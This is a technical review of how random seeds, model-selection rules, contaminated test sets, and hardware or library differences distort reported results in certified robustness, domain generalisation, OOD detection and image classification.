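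Two groups have measured how the seed affects these networks. Jovanović and colleagues trained two small architectures with IBP, using ten seeds for each. Mao and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network with six certified training methods, using three seeds for each method. The table compares their results with those for ordinary training.

| Training | Test images and limit | Seeds | Standard deviation of certified robustness, in points |
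|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MNIST, largest of several limits | 10 | 28.9 |
| Ordinary | Mars frost, largest of several limits | 10 | 11.8 |
| IBP, fully connected network | MNIST, 0.3 | 10 | 2.45 |
| IBP, convolutional network | MNIST, 0.3 | 10 | 0.56 |
| IBP, fully connected network | FashionMNIST (clothing), 0.3 | 10 | 1.82 |
| IBP, convolutional network | FashionMNIST (clothing), 0.3 | 10 | 0.86 |
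| Six certified methods | MNIST, 0.1 | 3 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Six certified methods | MNIST, 0.3 | 3 | 0.05 to 0.21 |
| Six certified methods | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 3 | 0.09 to 0.68 |
| Six certified methods | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3 | 0.18 to 0.62 |
| Six certified methods | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 3 | 0.19 to 0.42 |

The very large spread does not appear in the results from Mao and colleagues. A standard deviation from three seeds is unreliable, but no plausible error would turn 0.2 points into 28.9. On MNIST, the standard deviations for the six methods are no larger than chance could produce with 10,000 test images. A gain of 8.5 points between certified training methods would therefore be well beyond seed variation. For example, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a recent method called MTL-IBP averaged 64.00% and plain IBP 55.32%, and more seeds are unlikely to reverse their order. However, the study tested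 only methods that give deterministic guarantees. Randomised smoothing gives probabilistic guarantees and may behave differently.

Small gains remain doubtful. On MNIST at 0.3, the best published result was 0.52 points above IBP's. When Mao and colleagues tuned every method with similar care, the best method, TAPS, led by 0.15 points. Averaged over three seeds, its lead was 0.08 points, about the size of the standard error. The missing confidence intervals in the 11 papers matter most for gains this small.

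Reporting only the best seed can also distort the comparison. Jovanović and colleagues disclose in an appendix that the MNIST results for IBP in their main table are the best of ten seeds, because they had tuned the training settings on that seed. For the fully connected network, the table lists 74%, but the average over the ten seeds is 70.7%. A rival method, CROWN-IBP (R), scored 70.5% in a single run, so using IBP's average cuts its lead from 3.5 points to 0.2. IBP still leads clearly on the convolutional network, where it averages 86.1% against 75.4%.

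Mao and colleagues' results show a milder sign of the same problem. Their main table gives one certified accuracy for each of 30 combinations of method and test, and 23 of these are higher than the corresponding three-seed averages in their appendix. Without selection, about half should be higher. Most of the differences are only a few tenths of a point, but many of the gaps between methods are equally small.

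### Reporting a certified result

A paper that claims a better training method should give the certified robustness of every seed, or at least the number of seeds, the average and the standard deviation. It should also state how many images the verifier tried and how the researchers chose them, because the choice can change what the percentage means. For one benchmark in the verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues report that the designers removed images on which an attack succeeded and images that a simple verifier could prove robust, then kept 100 of the remaining images for each network. The share of these that a verifier proves robust is useful for comparing verifiers, but it is not an estimate of certified robustness on ordinary test images.

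Readers also need to know the verifier, its time limit and the share of images left undecided. They need the hardware and software too, because these can change a verification result. If a verifier proves robustness for 60% of images, finds counterexamples for 25% and runs out of time on 15%, the network is robust on between 60% and 75% of them. Readers given only the 60% figure can't tell whether any images were left undecided.

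*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) cut the verification time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image without changing its comparison of methods. This reduced verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. Shorter limits could leave time to verify more seeds, although these limits may not suit networks without certified training.

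Certified robustness should appear alongside clean accuracy, because training settings can raise one at the expense of the other. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the training method SABR reached 79.24% clean and 62.84% certified accuracy in its original publication, while Mao and colleagues got 77.86% and 63.61% with other settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos therefore recommend comparing each method's Pareto front, which consists of the settings that no other setting beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. By comparing fronts, they found that plain IBP remains competitive on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when clean accuracy matters most.

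They built each method's front from the best results of three searches of 100 settings each, which favours lucky training runs and gives no measure of seed variation. They also tuned on the test set, as is common. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, every front was worse. Training on fewer images may account for some of the decline, if they did not put the held-out images back before the final training. Researchers should report which images they used for tuning.

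Finally, the result should cover a range of perturbation sizes, with a curve for each seed, so that readers can see whether a gap at one limit comes from a small sideways shift or a consistent advantage. Jovanović and colleagues draw such curves to compare verification methods on a single network, and summarize each curve by the area under it. Computing the whole curve need not take much more computation than a few points on it. A proof at one limit also holds at all smaller limits, and a counterexample also works at all larger ones, so the verifier can skip many combinations of image and limit.

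## Domain generalisation methods compared under one protocol

Domain generalisation means training a model on several kinds of image, called domains, and testing it on a domain it has not seen. In PACS, a widely used collection of 9,991 images in seven classes, the domains are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A researcher might train on the first three and test on sketches, then repeat this with each of the other domains hidden. Training uses no images from the hidden domain, not even unlabelled ones.

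By 2020, researchers had developed more than thirty specialised training methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and tuning procedures. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) compared 13 of these methods under one protocol, DomainBed, and found that a well-tuned plain baseline did about as well as any of them.

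The baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the images from all the training domains and minimises the average error. Most of the specialised methods also use information about which domain each image came from, which ERM ignores. CORAL, for example, pushes the network's internal features towards the same mean and covariance in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every domain.

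### The DomainBed experiment

DomainBed has seven datasets. Two are synthetic versions of the MNIST digits, one coloured and one rotated. The other five contain real images and include PACS; Terra Incognita, which has wildlife photographs from four locations; and DomainNet, which has 586,575 images in six styles. DomainBed used ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet for the real images.

For each method and each hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that stay fixed during training. They trained a model with each combination and used a selection rule to pick one. They repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, so their error bars include variation from the hyperparameter search as well as from the random seed.

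The protocol requires 60 models for each method and hidden domain, plus extra models for one of the selection rules. The total was 58,000 models. The first preprint of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) covered nine methods, including ERM, and 45,900 networks, so the counts depend on the version. The published text names 13 methods, including ERM, but the results table has a fourteenth, VREx.

The table below gives average accuracy over the seven datasets. CORAL was the best specialised method under every selection rule.

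| Rule for choosing the model | ERM | CORAL | CORAL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 66.6% | 67.5% | 0.9 points |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 63.2% | 65.0% | 1.8 points |
| Images from the test domain ("oracle") | 68.7% | 69.2% | 0.5 points |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. This is true for the first and third rules, and under the first only four of the 13 specialised methods scored above ERM. Under the second rule, however, their table shows a 1.8-point lead over ERM, although much of it comes from Terra Incognita and Colored MNIST, where results varied a lot between repetitions.

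"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" reports that no method improved on ERM by a statistically significant amount. With only three repetitions, this is weak evidence that the methods perform equally well. If errors on the seven datasets are independent, the published standard errors give CORAL's 0.9-point lead over ERM a 95% interval from about 0 to 1.8 points. That lead is also exaggerated by selection, because CORAL is the best of 13 alternatives to ERM.

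The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's average on the five real datasets from 58.0% to 63.3%. A paper that tests a new method on the larger network but copies the baseline's score from an older paper that used the smaller one could therefore report a gain of several points even if the method had no effect.

### Three rules for choosing the final model

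In ordinary image classification, researchers choose hyperparameters on held-out images that resemble the test images. They cannot do this in domain generalisation, because the test domain is supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three alternatives.

- **Training-domain validation** sets aside a fifth of the images from each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that what works on familiar domains also works on the new one.
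- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains a model without each training domain in turn, tests it on the missing domain and averages the results. It then retrains on all the training domains with the best hyperparameters. This treats the domains as random draws from a larger population, which is a strong assumption when there are only three of them.
- **Test-domain validation**, the oracle rule, picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark methods. To limit the damage, they allowed one look per hyperparameter combination and no choice of when to stop training.

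Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, because someone with no labelled images from the new domain could not use it. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, go further and argue that accuracy on familiar images cannot identify the best model for unfamiliar ones without additional assumptions. They trained models to give the same answers on familiar images while relying on different visual cues, deliberately producing the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found between seeds. Choosing among such models requires outside knowledge.

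### How choosing on the test domain inflates a score

Suppose a researcher trains one method with four learning rates and gets these hypothetical accuracies.

| Learning rate | Held-out images from the training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 62% |
| B | 90% | 68% |
| C | 89% | 65% |
| D | 88% | 61% |

For the same method, training-domain validation selects A, which scores 62%, and the oracle rule selects B, which scores 68%. A rival that scores 65% under training-domain validation would win by 3 points if both methods used that rule, but would lose by 3 points if its score were compared with the first method's oracle score.

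Comparing methods under different model-selection rules can exaggerate the gap between them. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour predicts its label, but the relationship changes between domains. IRM scored 52.0% on this dataset with training-domain validation and 67.7% with the oracle rule, while ERM scored 51.5% and 57.8%. IRM's lead is 0.5 points if both use training-domain validation and 9.9 points if both use the oracle rule. Comparing IRM's oracle score with ERM's training-domain validation score would give a lead of 16.2 points.

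The oracle rule raised ERM's average score over all seven datasets by 2.1 points (the paper's text gives 2.3). That is more than CORAL's lead under any rule, so readers cannot interpret a gap of this size without knowing how each method's hyperparameters were chosen.

The number of settings tried matters too. Suppose a method's accuracy on the test domain is normally distributed over possible settings, with a mean of 64% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected score of the chosen setting is then as follows.

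| Settings tried | Oracle rule | Training-domain validation, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.3% | 64.7% |
| 20 | 67.7% | 65.1% |
| 100 | 69.0% | 65.5% |

The last column assumes that accuracy on the training domains has a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy on the test domain. Under the oracle rule, a researcher who tries 100 settings for a new method and 5 for the baseline would report a gain of 2.7 points even if the two methods were identical. Training-domain validation reduces the gain to 0.8 points but does not remove it. Papers therefore need to give every method the same search budget and report it. (Conference checklists commonly ask for hyperparameters, but the chosen values alone do not reveal how many others the researchers tried.)

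Giving each method the same number of trials does not make the searches fully equal, because twenty random draws cover the possible settings of two hyperparameters better than those of five. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that going beyond 20 trials did not improve their results significantly, which partly answers this objection. The range of values also matters, and a researcher can narrow it in advance using results from the test domain. A paper should therefore state the ranges and how the researchers chose them.

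### Later methods that claim gains

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concede that nobody can prove the general claim that no method beats ERM. Their result covers particular datasets, networks and search ranges. The specialised methods also tie with ERM partly because many of them behave like ERM when a hyperparameter is set to zero, so a hyperparameter search can end up close to ERM.

The strongest counterexample is SWAD (Cha and colleagues, 2021), which averages the network's weights over many training steps to find a solution where small changes to the weights barely affect the error. Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared it with nine other methods on five datasets in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024). They compiled one set of results for ordinary ImageNet pretraining from earlier work and produced two more for self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without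 labels. The table shows average accuracy for five of the ten methods.

| Method | ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | ResNet-50, self-supervised | Vision transformer, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6% | 65.7% | 71.8% |
| SWAD | 72.9% | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| CORAL | 70.9% | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| RSC | 69.0% | 67.9% | 72.0% |
| Fishr | 70.2% | 65.4% | 71.8% |

SWAD beat ERM on every dataset in all three comparisons. Some of its lead in the first column may come from longer training on DomainNet, but in the other two columns every method trained for the same number of steps. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that ERM can be beaten by 2 to 3 points. But because SWAD does not use domain labels, its success does not support the idea behind methods like CORAL and IRM that matching some property across domains helps on a new one.

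Fishr's small advantage over ERM disappeared with self-supervised pretraining, and RSC rose from seventh place to second. Yu and colleagues see these changes in rank as a warning about the old protocol, but the ranks are less informative than they look because the methods in second to seventh place in the last column are within 0.4 points of one another. To save computing time, Yu and colleagues ran a single search of 10 settings and retrained the best one with two more seeds, which takes 12 models instead of 60. Their error bars therefore leave out variation between searches.

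They also changed the search range for one method, MMD, because its training error did not fall with the original range. MMD moved from tenth place to fifth in the ResNet-50 comparison, but the ranking does not show how much of that came from the new range and how much from the new pretraining.

### Pretraining on the test domain

Yu and colleagues' main objection to DomainBed is that its networks were pretrained on labelled photographs from ImageNet, so a hidden domain of photographs is not really new to them. They compared fine-tuning the whole network with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. On OfficeHome, a collection of everyday objects in four styles, training only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy and fine-tuning gave 65.5%, which suggests that much of the performance came from ImageNet. On PACS sketches, which look least like ImageNet, fine-tuning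 gave 77.1% and training only the last layer gave 45.9%.

With self-supervised pretraining, fine-tuning did better on OfficeHome too (57.3% to 43.4% with the version Yu and colleagues adopted). They take this as a sign of less leakage, but it could also mean that self-supervised features are less useful before fine-tuning. Self-supervised networks are still trained on ImageNet's photographs, only without the labels, so the safest test is to train from scratch, but few domain generalisation datasets are large enough for that.

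Yu and colleagues also recommend testing each trained model on several hidden domains, because tuning one model to three domains is harder than tuning a separate model to each. In their four experiments, choosing the setting on a single test domain raised accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points. Choosing one setting for three test domains together reduced this gain by 35% to 79%.

The problem is larger for models trained on images from the web. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) surveys the large literature on adapting CLIP to new domains. But *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) points out that CLIP has probably seen sketches, cartoons and paintings in training. A high score on PACS sketches may show only that CLIP has learned from many sketches. The paper proposes tests with more varied and challenging data.

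Other researchers control the training data instead. In earlier work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, CLIP's generalisation fell to about the level of ImageNet-trained models. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) cites this as evidence that CLIP depends on the mixture of non-photographic domains in its training data. Its own experiments systematically add and remove domains and classes. More varied domains helped, but including a domain did not always help with classes missing from it. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests only combinations of concepts that never occur together in the pretraining data.

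These results leave the original dispute open for large models. If a new fine-tuning method improves CLIP's score on sketches, it may have helped CLIP generalise or preserved more of what CLIP learned about sketches in pretraining. Both are useful in practice, but only the first is domain generalisation. A paper needs to report the pretrained model's score before fine-tuning and what is known about the pretraining data.

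### Contaminated test sets

In OOD detection, a related task, a model must recognise when an image shows none of the classes it was trained on, so that it can decline to answer. The test images must therefore contain no objects from those classes, even in the background. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked this in *In or Out?* by examining 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet classifiers.

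In the Places test set, 59.5% of the images contained an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The figure was 57.0% for Species, 20.2% for ImageNet-O and 2.5% for a set of plants from iNaturalist. Some errors came from overlapping categories, such as hayfields in Places and hay in ImageNet. Others were incidental, such as an aeroplane in a photograph labelled "sky". These percentages exclude images the researchers found unclear, but even if none of the unclear images in Places contained an ImageNet object, the figure for Places would still be about 55%.

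Contamination penalises good detectors. The usual measure is the false positive rate, the share of supposedly unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of truly familiar ones. If a share c of the test set is contaminated, then

measured rate = c × a + (1 − c) × f

where a is the share of contaminated images that the detector accepts and f is its true false positive rate. A perfect detector has f = 0, but if it accepts 95% of the contaminated images, as it should, its measured rate on Species is 0.57 × 0.95, or 54%. One that recognised fewer of the known objects would get a better score.

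Bitterwolf and colleagues found this pattern in practice. One photograph shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and was marked wrong. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the scene for a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that it counted as correct. Removing the contaminated images from Species lowered the false positive rate by 25.6 points for a simple detector based on the classifier's confidence and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis detector, which uses the network's internal features. Contamination had therefore made the difference between the two detectors look smaller than it was.

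The researchers built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and inspected every image themselves. While checking, they looked at a vision transformer's top five predictions for each image. This may have made them more likely to spot the objects that vision transformers recognise, which would slightly favour such models. An independent check without the predictions would test whether it did.

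Medical images in a validation set can closely resemble training images without being exact copies. In *ReuScope*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) audited a public challenge on images from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera. The organisers had split the images at random into training and validation sets. All 41 videos from the largest source had frames in both sets, and the training frame nearest to a validation frame was typically the adjacent one. A search for identical files found none of these pairs, because neighbouring frames are not exact copies. Researchers who split by frame therefore need to report how many videos or patients appear in both sets.

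### Averages that hide a loss

An average over several shifts can rise while accuracy on one of them falls. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison with published results on four datasets, ERM averaged 81.9% and the best earlier method for each dataset averaged 81.6%. But ERM was 2.3 points behind on PACS and 4.1 points behind on PACS sketches, so a user who relied on the average to choose a model for sketches would choose the wrong one.

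Two methods can have similar averages but perform very differently on individual datasets. Under training-domain validation, ARM averaged 66.1% and ERM 66.6%, but ARM was 4.7 points better on Colored MNIST and 5.4 points worse on DomainNet. An equal average gives Colored MNIST, a synthetic set of coloured digits, the same weight as DomainNet, which has more than half a million images. No statistical rule determines whether that is right. The weights should reflect the shifts a user expects, so a paper should report the result for each shift as well as the average.

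Pooling images instead of averaging scores across datasets gives the largest source the most influence. In the endoscopy challenge, that source supplied 72% of the validation images. When Choi and colleagues removed it from training, balanced accuracy (the average over classes of the share classified correctly) fell from 82.5% to 61.2% on the full validation set. On images from the other sources, it rose by 1.38 points (95% interval 0.43 to 2.34). These results suggest that whether to include the source should depend on where the model will be used. The researchers caution that the fall does not measure how much leakage had inflated the original score, because removing the source also removed useful examples.

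Even on a clean test set, a good average can hide a complete failure. On NINCO, the detector with the best average false positive rate, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis method, still accepted 98% of photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of photographs of doughnuts. The same method with another network, ConvNeXt, accepted every completely black image, which a blocked or broken camera could produce. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for every class and counting passes and failures on simple synthetic tests separately, so that a good average cannot hide the failures.

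## The same model on different hardware and software

Two laboratories can run the same trained network on the same photograph and get slightly different outputs, because computers round their results and different machines add numbers in different orders. The difference rarely changes the label of an ordinary photograph. It matters more during training, where small differences grow, and for images that lie almost exactly between two classes. Changing the software can have much larger effects. In one comparison, converting a network from one software library to another changed its label on every test image.

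### Why the order of addition matters

A neural network's calculations consist mostly of multiplying numbers and adding up the products. Computers store these numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every step. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023), illustrate the consequence with an imaginary computer that keeps one significant digit. It stores whole numbers up to 10 exactly but rounds larger ones to the nearest multiple of 10. Suppose it has to add 7, 4 and −5:

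(7 + 4) − 5 = 10 − 5 = 5

7 + (4 − 5) = 7 − 1 = 6

The exact answer is 6. In the first calculation the computer rounds 11 to 10, and the later steps cannot recover the lost unit.

Real networks usually work with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven decimal digits, so a single addition loses far less. But one output can depend on millions of additions. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) used more precise 64-bit numbers to sum lists of random numbers before and after shuffling them. The two totals differed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a list of 100 numbers and by up to 4 × 10⁻¹³ for a list of a million.

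Several features of a machine affect the order in which it adds numbers. Vector instructions let a processor add many pairs of numbers at once, and newer processors can handle more pairs. To sum 64 numbers, a processor that handles eight pairs at a time keeps eight running totals and then combines them, while one that handles 16 keeps 16 totals. The two processors group the same numbers differently, so they round differently.

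Dividing a sum among parallel threads has a similar effect. Graphics processors (GPUs), which researchers use to train most networks, run thousands of threads at once. In the simplest scheme, each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions can change from run to run. This also happens on ordinary processors (CPUs). Shanmugavelu and colleagues repeated one parallel sum ten times on a CPU and got five different totals, which differed only in the last few digits. When they fixed the order of the additions, all ten totals were identical.

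The software may also use different algorithms for the same operation. Vision networks rely heavily on convolution, which slides a small grid of weights over an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. To do this quickly, some algorithms rearrange the image into a large matrix, while others transform the image and the weights to reduce the number of multiplications, which adds further rounding errors. On a GPU, TensorFlow, Google's deep learning library, times the available algorithms just before processing the first image and uses the fastest for each layer. It times each algorithm only once, so a brief delay elsewhere in the computer can change which one it selects.

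A fixed random seed does not prevent any of this, because it does not affect which thread finishes first or which convolution algorithm is fastest in the timing test.

### One trained network on 75 machines

Schlögl and colleagues measured how much these effects change the output of a network whose weights are fixed. They ran image classifiers with the same software on 75 hardware configurations, 64 with CPUs and 11 with GPUs, and compared the class probabilities bit by bit. For the same network and image, the 75 configurations produced up to 26 different sets of probabilities.

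Each CPU gave the same output every time, but the outputs differed between CPUs. Depending on the network, the 64 configurations produced between 3 and 16 different outputs. On machines with two cores, the differences matched the vector instructions each processor supported. The nine processor designs gave five different outputs with two cores but only three with 16, because each core's share of the work had become too small for the widest vector instructions.

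The GPUs varied more. No two of them produced identical outputs, and 39 of 99 GPU outputs changed when Schlögl and colleagues repeated the calculation on the same GPU. These changes came from the choice of convolution algorithm. In 33 repetitions on one Nvidia P100, the software used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs. Once the researchers accounted for the algorithms, the outputs were repeatable, so threads finishing in a different order did not cause these changes.

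Schlögl and colleagues measured the size of the deviations by counting how many of the 23 stored fraction bits in a 32-bit number agreed before the first difference. In single convolutions the count fell as the number of multiplications rose, and at the largest sizes it reached zero for at least one value. A count of zero does not imply a deviation of at least a factor of two, as they interpret it. In decimal notation, 1.999 and 2.001 have no leading digits in common although they differ by only 0.1%. The measure takes the worst case over all the values in a layer, so it is likely to pick out such pairs. In the complete network they examined layer by layer, the count never reached zero. Some layers also reduced the deviations, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero.

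Label changes were rare on natural images. A label changes only if the deviation is larger than the gap between the two highest scores, and few images have a gap that small. Suppose that 2% of test images have a gap below 0.01, that gaps within this range are evenly spread, and that moving to another machine changes the gap by at most 0.000002. Then the label could change for at most one image in 250,000. A researcher who compared two machines on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would expect to find a changed label in no more than one of every five comparisons. Identical accuracies on two machines therefore do not show that the outputs are identical.

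### Converting a network to another library

*DeltaNN* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023; latest version March 2024) reports much larger differences. The study covered three ImageNet classifiers (MobileNetV2, ResNet101 and InceptionV3), each available in four deep learning libraries: PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite, a lighter version for phones and small devices. It used common tools to convert each network from every library to every other, then compared the top label before and after conversion on 5,500 images.

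| Outcome | Conversions |
|---|---|
| The conversion failed | 11 |
| Every label stayed the same | 10 |
| Some or all labels changed | 15 |
| Total | 36 |

Of the 15 conversions that changed labels, 11 changed more than 35% of labels. Converting ResNet101 from TensorFlow Lite to Keras changed every label. The conversions from TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite to PyTorch changed none.

Louloudakis and colleagues traced the cause in a milder case, where converting InceptionV3 from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite changed 4% of labels. One label changed from cottontail rabbit to llama, and another from black grouse to bee. The conversion tool had altered the network's weights by 0.0003 on average and by up to 0.011. When they restored the original weights, all the differences disappeared.

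They suggest that rounding may have altered the weights, or that the tool may have copied them incorrectly. Ordinary 32-bit rounding is an unlikely cause because it changes a weight close to 1 by at most 0.00000006, and the average alteration was about 5,000 times larger. A fault in the tool, or an unnoticed switch to lower precision, would better explain a change of that size.

In the same study, Louloudakis and colleagues ran the unconverted networks on four GPUs, from a mobile chip to a server model, and with three levels of compiler optimisation. One level allowed the compiler to break the standard rules for floating-point arithmetic. None of these changes altered a label. If a comparison finds no changes in 5,500 independent images, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of change is about 3/5,500, or 0.05%. The finding agrees with the results from the 75 machines, where the outputs differed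 in their digits but seldom in their labels. The 100% figure is therefore evidence about conversion tools, not GPUs.

Networks with the same name can also differ between libraries before any conversion. ResNet101 was 81.9% accurate in PyTorch and 77.0% accurate in TensorFlow. The libraries' developers had trained their versions separately, and the PyTorch version had a slightly different architecture. A paper that uses ResNet101 as its baseline should identify the exact weights file, because readers can't tell from the name which version it used, and the 4.9-point gap is larger than many published improvements.

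### Reading and resizing the image

Before a network can classify a photograph, other software must decode the image file into pixel values, resize the image and usually crop it. Libraries can differ at each step. Suppose a program must shrink a row of four alternating black and white pixels, with values 0, 255, 0 and 255, to two pixels. A program that keeps every other pixel returns 0 and 0, which is black. A program that averages neighbouring pixels returns 127.5 twice, which is grey. Real photographs rarely contain such fine stripes, but edges and textures cause milder versions of the problem, such as the jagged circles in the comparison of four libraries that Liao and colleagues describe.

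The smallest possible difference in decoding is large compared with a rounding error. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale is 0.0039, about 130,000 times the largest rounding error in a 32-bit number just below 1. That step is also about half the perturbation limit of 0.008 used in the seed experiment on certified robustness, so two decoders that differ by one step at a pixel already differ there by about half of what an attack is allowed to change.

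Image size can also differ between libraries. Louloudakis and colleagues found that the TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite networks took images of 299 by 299 pixels, 78% more pixels than the more usual 224 by 224. They used the recommended preprocessing for each network and library, and acknowledge that errors in this step could affect results. Anyone who compares accuracies across libraries should check that the image sizes match, because the effect of resolution could be mistaken for an effect of the library.

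Preprocessing needs particular care with corrupted images. Averaging each block of four pixels into one halves the standard deviation of the noise if the noise on each pixel is independent. Adding speckle to a large photograph and then shrinking it therefore makes an easier test than shrinking the photograph first. JPEG compression also alters the noise. Researchers who recreate a benchmark's corruptions with their own code may therefore produce a different test under the same name. They should use the image files supplied with the benchmark, without resizing them further. If they have to generate their own files, they should release them.

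Numerical precision is another setting easy to leave out of a paper. Schlögl and colleagues ran one network at three precisions on a range of CPUs and counted the distinct outputs.

| Precision | Largest relative rounding error | Different outputs across CPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 1 in 2,000 | 3 |
| 32-bit | about 1 in 17 million | 9 |
| 64-bit | about 1 in 9 × 10¹⁵ | 4 |

The 16-bit format gives fewer different outputs because coarse rounding often turns slightly different numbers into the same one. It is less accurate, though, because every machine's output is further from the exact result. It also doesn't make machines agree predictably. Processors of a single AMD design fell into all three groups, depending on how many cores they had. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows how differences can survive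 coarse rounding, using the example of adding 10.02, about 13.16 and 0.2 in two different orders. The two 32-bit totals differ slightly and lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the 16-bit totals differ as well.

### How training amplifies small differences

In training, each update to the weights depends on the previous ones, so a difference in the last digit can grow until two networks give different answers. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) measured this by training a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 five times under each of several conditions. For each pair of networks, they calculated the share of test images that the two labelled differently.

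| Processor | Initial weights and order of training images | Average accuracy | Images labelled differently by two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | New for each run | 91.66% | 7.96% |
| CPU | Same for each run | 91.76% | 0% |
| GPU | Same for each run | 91.75% | 3.7% |

With everything else fixed, the CPU runs were identical. The GPU runs had different weights within 100 training steps, and by the end of training any two networks disagreed on about 370 of the 10,000 test images. That is nearly half as many as CPU runs disagreed on when the initial weights and image order were changed. Yet accuracy on the GPU varied by only about 0.1 percentage points.

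Accuracy varies so little because most of the disagreements cancel out. If exactly one network were right on each of the 370 images, and chance decided which, the difference in the number of correct answers would have a standard deviation of √370, or about 19 images, which is 0.19 points. The observed variation implies a slightly smaller standard deviation of 0.14 points for the difference between two runs, as expected, since both networks are wrong on some of the 370 images.

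This effect therefore matters mainly for papers that discuss individual images rather than only average accuracy. If a paper shows attribution maps for a few photographs, retraining the network on the same GPU with the same seed could change its prediction on about one photograph in 27.

Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, argue that GPU randomness matters more than the seed. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in 50 runs with the same seed and 50 with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.020 with the same seed and 0.027 with different seeds. From the ratio of the two, 0.74, they conclude that about three quarters of the variation comes from the GPU.

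This overstates the same-seed share of the variation, because variances add up and standard deviations do not. The same-seed share of the variance is 0.74², or 55%. If the accuracies are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.74 ratio runs from 0.56 to 0.98, so the share could be anywhere from 31% to 96%.

The published standard deviation of 0.020 for accuracy also looks oddly large. It equals 2 percentage points, about ten times the 0.20 points in Picard's longer CIFAR-10 runs and 20 times the spread in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' experiment. For the loss, the error measure that training minimises, Morin and Willetts give standard deviations of 0.0030 and 0.0035. Those values would be more plausible for accuracy, so the two columns in their table may be swapped. If so, the ratio for accuracy is 0.87, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.16, and GPU randomness could account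 for as much variation as a new seed does. Either way, the experiment supports the more modest conclusion that fixing the seed on a GPU removes only part of the variation between runs.

### Thirteen processors and four software environments

Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023), in *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, varied both hardware and software. They took three Keras example programs that recognise handwritten digits, judge whether film reviews are positive, and detect credit card fraud. They modified the programs to run deterministically and ran each one five times on every combination of 13 processor types (ten CPUs and three GPUs) and four software environments, producing 780 results. The environment alone produced a range in accuracy of more than 6 percentage points.

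The 6-point range came from the film reviews and the fraud data. All the digit-recognition runs exceeded 99%, so their range was less than 1 point. The study therefore provides no evidence that changing machines moves a vision model's accuracy by 6 points. It also does not prove that image classifiers are more stable, because digit recognition is so easy that accuracy had little room to vary.

Coakley and colleagues also report a range, which exaggerates the spread, as it did in Picard's seed scan. If results from the 52 combinations of processor and software followed a bell curve, the expected range would be about 4.5 standard deviations, so a range of 6 points would mean a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. More importantly, Coakley and colleagues did not compare these results with runs using different seeds. Rounding differences during training can act like a change of seed, so the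 same programs might have varied just as much on one machine with several seeds. In that case, testing on more machines would not reveal any uncertainty that repeated training misses.

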